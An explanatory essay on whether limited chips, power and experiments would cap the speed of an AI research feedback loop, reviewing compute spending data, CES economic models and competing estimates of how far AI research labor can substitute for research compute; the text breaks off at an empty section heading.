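# Do physical infrastructure limits cap the speed of an AI research feedback loop?

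## The research loop and the physical inputs it runs on

In an AI research feedback loop, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, which speed up the research further. Computer scientists have speculated about machines that design their own successors since Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. The early stages of such a loop are now visible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, report in their review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

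The loop depends on physical inputs as well as software. AI models run on specialized chips in data centers that draw large amounts of electricity, hardware breaks, and experiments take time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, sketches several futures for AI research. In the most extreme, AI systems improve themselves without human help, and only compute (computing power) limits the pace, according to a summary by the news site The Decoder. Researchers disagree about how tight that limit would be. Some expect a shortage of compute to keep the loop near its present speed, while others expect automated researchers to find ways around the shortage.

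### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop starts with an idea. Someone codes the idea and tests it in experiments, a large training run builds it into a new model, and the new model then works as a researcher. One past improvement was to remove the many duplicate passages in web text before training, which improves the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts this among the easy gains that AI research has already used up.

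A human researcher can have such an idea without using a computer, but an automated researcher, meaning an AI system that does research tasks humans used to do, needs chips even to think of it. The chips hold the model in memory, generate its reasoning one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and draw power throughout. Both this reasoning and writing the program that finds and deletes the duplicates use inference compute, which is computing power that runs trained models.

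The researcher then trains two small models, one on the original text and one on the cleaned text. If the model trained on the cleaned text performs better, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Near-frontier experiments, which run at a scale close to that of the largest current models, use the most research compute. Experiments also leave much machine time unused. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging as reasons chips do less useful work in research than in a final training run.

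The final training run takes everything that survived the tests and produces the model that the company will release. It uses training compute, and the physical side of it comes down to one multiplication:

operations performed = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. For the chips in their study, Denain and Wu use a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and a utilization between 15% and 35% in the main phase of training. Ten thousand such chips at 25% utilization would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The same run would take 180 days with half as many chips, or with all 10,000 if failures and idle periods cut utilization to 12.5%. A company can therefore use fewer chips if it trains for longer, and better-functioning hardware reduces the chips or time needed, but every chip needs power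 for the whole run. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, and consider them the most important slow process in the loop. Developers could avoid the wait by training an existing model further, although nobody knows how much it can improve this way.

Once the new model exists, it works as a researcher, and inference compute sets how many copies can work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate this number for OpenAI, which can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which is one human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would need about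 as much compute to run as today's models, and that every token goes to research rather than to customers. Even 200,000 automated researchers, a hundredth of the central estimate, would far outnumber the thousands of people who now do research at the leading companies, and their experiments would all have to share the same machines.

### Software alone, or new chips as well

A company can get more out of a fixed stock of chips by improving the algorithms that run on them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of those algorithms. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the operations, a thousand chips can do the work of two thousand, so effective compute doubles. In Tadepalli's notation, this is X = ν(A) × Z, where Z is the physical stock, A is the level of AI technology, and ν(A) is the research work that one unit of compute performs at that level.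 The research loop itself raises ν, while raising Z requires factories and construction crews.

This is why much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Under Tadepalli's definition, the number of human researchers is also fixed, and the growth rate of AI technology must keep rising as the technology improves, so a brief spurt does not qualify. Hardware is held fixed because improving it takes longer. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI systems can also help design better chips or automate the factories that make them, but these wider loops run more slowly.

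Two studies that agree on whether compute is a bottleneck may be about different kinds of compute. Tadepalli's model covers only inference compute. It describes when AI labor can replace human labor, and Tadepalli says it leaves open whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop a software intelligence explosion. A company with ample inference compute can still run short of research compute, at least until it moves chips from inference to research, which leaves fewer chips for running automated researchers.

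### Where the compute and the money go

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so the best figures come from stock-market filings and press reports. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and final training runs made up 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

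These estimates are very uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from a single video model whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. The figures also measure dollars rather than operations, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of dollars, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Still, the three companies differ greatly in size and business model, and at each of them the final run may take up most of the schedule but accounts for less than half of R&D compute spending, with much of the rest going to experiments to find out what works.

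Epoch AI has also divided the total expenses of three companies by type. The shares below follow from its dollar figures.

| Company and period | Total expenses | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

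The Anthropic row rests on press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. "Inference compute" in this table means the cost of serving customers. Automated researchers also use inference, but companies would normally book that under R&D. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for audited disclosures of compute use, classifies it the same way. It also adds a category for idle compute (spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use), which is often hidden in budgets. All three companies spent more on R&D compute than on staff and everything else in the last column combined.

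These are figures for 2025, and spending has risen steeply since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That growth makes the recent record harder to interpret, because AI systems became useful researchers in the same years that their makers were acquiring many more chips. Part of the growth came from taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A company in that position can expand faster than the world's supply for some years, but once a few companies hold most of the chips, their growth depends on how fast factories make new ones.

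Anthropic published its own measurements on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that during one week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, or about 12% counting only the research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because they exclude work that serves both safety and capability.

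These percentages divide compute by purpose, so they do not show how much went to experiments and how much to training. Safety work took 12% of the compute for AI-run research and 6% of all R&D compute. If the total includes AI-run research, that research used no more than about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total.

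### How much of the research AI already does

In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported how much of its model development was automated. It collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, and had Claude, its AI model, investigate how people and AI systems carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then graded each kind of work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and Claude, but none reached AL5.

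The share that Claude led rose quickly. 凤凰网 puts it at under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues date the 1% figure to March. AI's share of coding rose similarly, a little earlier. By Anthropic's count, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

The 26% figure is a share of work, not a speed-up. A company can hand a quarter of its work to AI and move only slightly faster if the remaining work takes most of the time, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the speed-up itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. The measurements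 show that the loop already runs with people still in it, and that the human part is shrinking fast enough for the machine part to deserve attention.

### Three meanings of "cap"

People who say that physical limits will cap the loop may mean that it never accelerates, that it accelerates up to a ceiling, or that it accelerates late. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that a loop with no limits would double the pace of AI progress every two years, with the pace measured as a multiple of today's.

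| | Today | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| No acceleration | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Ceiling at 3× | 1× | 2× | 3× | 3× |
| Delay of two years | 1× | 1× | 2× | 4× |

With no acceleration, many automated researchers are added but progress continues at its present rate, perhaps because every additional idea has to wait for the same machines. That rate is still fast compared with most technologies. Under the ceiling, progress speeds up until a year's worth at today's pace takes four months, then gets no faster. The delayed loop makes the same progress as the unlimited loop two years later, as might happen if acceleration had to wait for a new generation of data centers.

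In year 2 the delayed loop looks exactly like the loop that never accelerates, and the loop with a ceiling looks exactly like the one with no limit. Observations from the first years cannot distinguish these cases without an explanation of what limits the loop. Some ceiling must exist because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, AI progress must eventually run into computational and physical limits. The dispute is about its height, which matters because a ceiling at three times today's pace would rule out most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, while one at a thousand times would rule out almost nothing.

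### Scarce machines and better researchers

Expectations about the cap tend to start from one of two intuitions. The first is that ideas are plentiful and tests are scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research as a process with two inputs, cognitive labor and research compute. Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that both matter because researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas work, and compute is of little use until someone has an experiment worth running. If a laboratory has ten times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher gets a tenth of the machine time. Smaller experiments would let researchers run more tests on the same chips, but the value of some ideas is clear only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language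 models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low, so a laboratory that could run only small tests might have passed it over.

The second intuition is that a good researcher learns more from each test and needs fewer of them. Much of a laboratory's compute goes to ideas that fail, and a researcher who could predict which ones would fail could save that compute. There is some evidence that AI systems can acquire this skill. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones in certain cases, and more research could improve the extrapolations. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, and some algorithmic advances may need no experiments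 at all. Chan and colleagues also suggest the reverse thought experiment. If there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, even with the same chips.

Both intuitions are partly right, and they are compatible. A laboratory can be short of machines and still get more from them when its researchers improve. The two camps disagree about how much extra labor it takes to make up for a missing chip, and whether supplying that much remains feasible as the labor grows from thousands of researchers to millions. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution.

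## How research output depends on labor and compute together

Most economic models of AI research build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is how fast algorithms improve. A is the quality of the algorithms, the factor that turns physical compute into effective compute. K is research compute, and L is cognitive labor, which can come from people or from automated researchers. F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort, and the constant θ only sets the scale.

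The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If φ equals 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. At φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a company whose algorithms have become four times better needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

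The exponent λ is at most 1. It accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time. At λ = 0.5, a company has to quadruple its research effort to double the speed of progress.

The two exponents determine the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a simple version of the model with cognitive labor as the only input. Once AI does all the research, labor grows in step with A, and progress accelerates without limit if r is greater than 1. Epoch AI warns that this version overstates the case for runaway progress, because experiments probably matter too and better software may do little to reduce the compute they need. To include experiments, a modeler has to choose a form for F.

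### Where the ceiling comes from

The usual choice is the CES function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is a transformation of σ that simplifies the algebra. The weight on compute, γ, lies between 0 and 1. Setting today's compute and labor to 1 makes today's research effort 1 as well, so every other result is a multiple of today's.

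When ρ is positive (σ above 1), labor and compute are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is 0 (σ = 1), the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). With γ = 0.5, every doubling of labor adds about 41% to research effort. When ρ is negative (σ below 1), labor and compute are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits research effort, however much labor is added.

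To find the ceiling, hold K at 1 and let L grow. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L rises. At ρ = −0.2 it falls from 1 to 0.63 when labor grows tenfold and to 0.25 when labor grows a thousandfold. With unlimited labor the whole labor term vanishes, only γ remains inside the brackets, and research effort approaches

maximum F = γ^(1/ρ)

At γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an infinite number of researchers would produce 32 times today's research effort. The table gives other cases, all with γ = 0.5 and compute fixed.

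| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first column of results shows that a company that multiplied its research labor by ten would get 2.8 times the effort at ρ = −0.2, where the ceiling is 32, and 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas, where there is no ceiling. No company measures its research well enough to tell these apart, so a company could not learn from early experience whether it faced a ceiling.

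These ceilings apply to effort, F, while the speed of progress depends on F^λ. If λ is 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress less than six times faster. Tom Davidson uses the same formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) but treats its output as the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1.

Davidson also assumes γ = 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company's spending can be used to check this value. A company that minimizes its costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on it brings as much research as the last dollar spent on any other. If compute takes 59% of the budget, 1% more compute costs 0.59% of the budget and should raise research effort by 0.59%. With both inputs normalized to 1, γ equals compute's share of the budget,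 which is 0.59 in this example.

According to press reports, OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. That puts γ near 0.59, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to about 14. But the result is very sensitive to which costs are counted. If research compute includes everything in OpenAI's estimated $5 billion of R&D compute except final training runs, γ rises to about 0.87 and the ceiling falls to 2. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is only 40% of what AI companies pay their researchers. If the $700 million leaves out the other 60%, γ is about 0.36 and the ceiling is 157. So even if ρ were known exactly, these figures would not show whether the ceiling is low enough to matter. The estimate of γ will also be off if a company misjudges the value of its inputs, because its spending reflects what it believes they are worth.

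### When the loop runs away

So far labor has been a number that someone chooses. In the feedback loop, better algorithms supply it. Whitfill and Wu suppose that a company has an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute to run. Total labor is then

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is human labor and K_inf is the stock of inference compute. Each doubling of A doubles the number of automated researchers on the same chips. Putting this L into the equation for progress gives three conditions for explosive growth, in which the growth rate of A keeps rising without limit:

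| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

If σ is above 1, labor eventually dominates research effort, so F grows in proportion to A. The speed of progress then grows as A^(φ+λ), and growth is explosive if that exponent exceeds 1 or, equivalently, if r exceeds 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, only the labor part of F grows, which weakens the loop by a factor of 1 − γ. Explosive growth then requires r to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when compute's weight is one half.

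If σ is below 1, F can never exceed its ceiling, however many automated researchers the company runs. Research effort becomes practically constant, so any further acceleration has to come from A^φ alone. That requires φ above 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier to find. But if φ were above 1, a constant team of human researchers would also have produced explosive growth without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the equivalent exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. With complementary inputs and a fixed stock of chips, growth in this model therefore fades in the long run.

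### How far progress can speed up first

The long run may be far off. Suppose automation multiplies research labor by 1,000, which is less than the estimate of 20 million automated researchers at OpenAI would imply. Let φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, so r = 2, slightly above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. The table gives the growth rate of A as a multiple of the rate just before automation, with compute fixed throughout.

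| Improvement in A since automation | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.8× | 10.4× | 32× |
| 10-fold | 1.2× | 4.9× | 32× |
| 100-fold | 0.4× | 2.0× | 32× |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1× | 0.7× | 32× |

None of these columns meets the condition for explosive growth, although Cobb-Douglas is exactly at the threshold. Progress can still speed up substantially for a time when σ is below 1. At ρ = −0.2, the loop eventually becomes slower than it was before automation, but algorithms first become 100 times more efficient. That gain takes about one year in this example, compared with a little over four years at the old pace if efficiency was tripling every year before automation.

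The acceleration in this example is a single jump followed by a decline. Progress can also sustain its own acceleration for a while. Cunningham and colleagues give a test for this that does not depend on the form of F. Progress accelerates whenever a 1% rise in A, counted through every path by which A affects research, raises the speed of progress by more than 1%. In the CES model with fully automated labor, this total percentage effect is φ plus λ times labor's current share, meaning the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more labor.

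When inputs are complementary, labor's share falls as labor becomes abundant. At ρ = −0.2, the share starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.39 after labor grows tenfold, 0.20 after a thousandfold and 0.09 after a hundred-thousandfold. With a more optimistic φ of 0.7 and λ of 1, the total effect starts at 1.2, so progress accelerates by itself until labor's share falls to 0.3. This happens after labor has grown about 70-fold at ρ = −0.2, or only about eightfold at ρ = −0.4.

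Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and identify other ways they can end. One is that some algorithms are already close to their natural limits. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip reach 50% of the chip's potential, AI can at most double their efficiency, however many automated researchers work on them.

### Does AI research fit the formula?

In a blog post that Davidson quotes, researchers at Epoch AI argued that labor and compute are complements. They said they knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked to other parts of the economy, where complementarity is common. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that with that elasticity, a software-driven acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency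 had improved tenfold. Davidson was unsure how they got that number, but the example above shows one way to get a similar limit, eightfold.

The history of AI gives some further support. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved about equally fast, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But labor has never grown a thousandfold while compute stood still, so neither observation shows what would happen if it did.

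Davidson has several objections to using factory data here. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after thinking through what unlimited researchers could do and discussing it with people in the field. Such researchers could optimize every layer of the software, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. Davidson's view of the ceiling is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

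Another objection is that organizations adapt. Over short periods, a factory with twice the workers and the same machines gains little, but over decades economies adopt production methods that suit whatever they have in abundance, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could adjust AI research in the same way within days or weeks. They would need only one route to better AI that makes good use of abundant labor, and could focus on that. But part of the adjustment would be finding out which new methods work, and that may itself require experiments.

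The estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. An AI research loop could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. This weakens the case for a low ceiling but is not evidence for a high one.

#### Smarter labor and more labor

The standard equation measures labor in a single unit, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli illustrates this problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

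Factory data show what happens when a company hires more workers of the same kind, but automated researchers may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, which is weak evidence, but their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that guess is right, the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4 is too low, since researchers better than today's best are surely possible.

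Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks to separate the two kinds of improvement. Better efficiency provides more AI labor for the tasks AI can already do, and better capability increases the share of tasks it can do. The tasks are complements, so those that still need people limit total output. If α is the automated share, unlimited AI labor can raise research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ now measures how well one task substitutes for another. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 6 times the human-only level when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. A more capable AI system raises this limit, but more copies of the same system only bring output closer to it.

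Tadepalli's limit comes from scarce human labor, but a similar effect could apply to research compute. If better researchers can use reasoning to answer some questions that once required an experiment, compute's weight in the formula, γ, falls. At ρ = −0.2, cutting γ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, with no change in σ.

#### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's most far-reaching objection is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow with A, and since F has constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles the output), research effort also grows in proportion to A. Because neither input stays fixed, the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1 however complementary the inputs are,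 that is, whatever the value of σ.

The standard reply is that researchers need near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu build this into a second version of their model, which replaces compute in F with the number of such experiments:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute, K_tra is the training compute of a frontier model, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same proportion, so A cancels out of the ratio. With the stock of chips fixed, E stays constant unless x improves or the company shifts compute from training to research. When E is constant, the ceiling returns whenever σ is below 1. A constant x does not change the conditions for explosive growth, however large it is.

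Davidson answers that this argument doesn't fit the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. Davidson's reply is weaker for a single company, which can take a growing share of the world's chips and expand its experiments along with its training runs. The number of researchers also rose, which could have offset some of the shortage.

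Chan and colleagues identify a similar crux in their review of the evidence. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ and got opposite results depending on which version of the model they used.

Even a laboratory that can run plenty of experiments could lack enough compute for training. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In an extreme version of this pattern, AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, research could still advance quickly, but it would not improve the models until the company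 had a larger cluster to train on.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would do little to slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion, when total cognitive labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. The first table supports this at the lower end of that range, but at the upper end, research effort is 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times under Cobb-Douglas, a threefold difference. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The hundredfold gain in the example above would fall far short of that threshold.

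### Limits on working in parallel

All these versions keep λ constant, so a company can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough of both inputs. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

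AI research has sequential steps of its own, since some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or other technical advances. Automated researchers also have to divide up tasks, avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their results. They should do this better than people, since new copies can start with everything the existing ones know and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which the limit would apply again at a higher level.

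In Trammell's model, either the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time limits research effort, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves at least as fast as the inputs grow, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate of AI technology once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell proposes testing for this limit by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and observing when additional agents stop helping.

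## Estimates of how far labor can replace research compute

In the CES model, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort only if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate σ from data on AI companies, and they got one value far above 1 and another close to 0. Most other numbers in the debate come from ordinary industries, and some are values of a different elasticity also written σ.

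Three elasticities are easy to confuse here. The first, between labor and research compute, measures how far extra researchers can make up for missing machine time, and it determines whether the ceiling exists. The second, between research tasks such as designing an experiment and debugging a training run, determines how much a company gains when AI speeds up some tasks and leaves the rest to people. This is the σ in Tadepalli's task model. The third is narrower and relates two parts of a researcher's working day, writing code and everything else. A company can have a low value for one elasticity and a high value for another. For example, its researchers might have no use for more code without more time to think, even if chips were never scarce.

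### What companies bought when prices changed

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, such a company buys more compute per employee. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of machine time, the price makes no difference. If compute easily replaces people, even a small price change leads to a large shift. With a CES function, this becomes an equation that a standard regression can estimate:

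ln(K_res / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K_res is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and the company responds with 5% more compute per employee, σ is about 0.5. If it responds with 20% more, σ is about 1.9. When an input gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

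The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the listed periods add up to only 25. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, an assumption they consider borderline for 2024.

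Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu took average wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using.

With raw compute as the input, σ is estimated at 2.58, a value at which there is no ceiling. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

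Their other version supposes that researchers need near-frontier experiments. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a frontier training run, so the equation gains a term for training compute, K_tra:

ln(K_res / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) × ln(K_tra) + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with data errors included. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a company that kept running the same number of near-frontier experiments would gain nothing from adding researchers. With the larger standard error, the estimate is also consistent with values up to about 0.7. At 0.7, with equal weights on labor and compute, the ceiling is about five times today's research effort.

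### Why the same data give opposite answers

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company raises its research compute per employee 100-fold. Compute per employee rose by the square of the factor by which the price fell, so σ is 2. Now suppose the frontier training run also grew 100-fold over the same period. A near-frontier experiment needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee. Measured in experiments, the quantity did not change when the price rose tenfold, so σ is 0.

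In the data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. Companies' spending on compute kept rising. This suggests that companies readily replaced labor with compute as it got cheaper, if research depends on the total number of computing operations. But if research depends on near-frontier experiments, it suggests that companies kept paying for them as they got more expensive because labor could not easily replace them.

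Whitfill and Wu note that the raw-compute version has better data. But adding training compute to the equation drastically changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. For this reason, they preferred the near-frontier version in a draft posted online for comment, and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They also conceded a weakness in this argument, since an extra variable can make a badly specified equation worse. In the published paper, they do not choose between the two versions.

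### No one measured research compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, the main quantity in their study. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio of research to training compute, so their raw-compute regression actually tracks training compute per employee. In the near-frontier regression, the assumption fixes the number of experiments at the same value every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. Because this regression has no independent information about experiments, it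 is weak evidence that researchers cannot do without them. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

The one-third figure is also far from later estimates. In the breakdown of OpenAI's spending, final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024. One reader of the draft calculated that the draft's method implied research compute worth about $30 million for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone.

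Whitfill and Wu replied that a constant error would not bias σ, because it is absorbed into the constant term, and that only an error that moves with relative prices would. They are right about the algebra, but compute got cheaper throughout the period, so any steady trend in the ratio would be related to prices. There may well have been such a trend. Davidson, in a discussion under the Forethought essay, guessed with little confidence that the largest training runs took far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2015 and that this was no longer true a decade later. If research compute per employee in the invented example grew only 30-fold while the frontier run grew 100-fold, the estimates of σ would be about 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 0. They would still fall on opposite sides of 1, but much closer to it.

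### Prices that move together with technology

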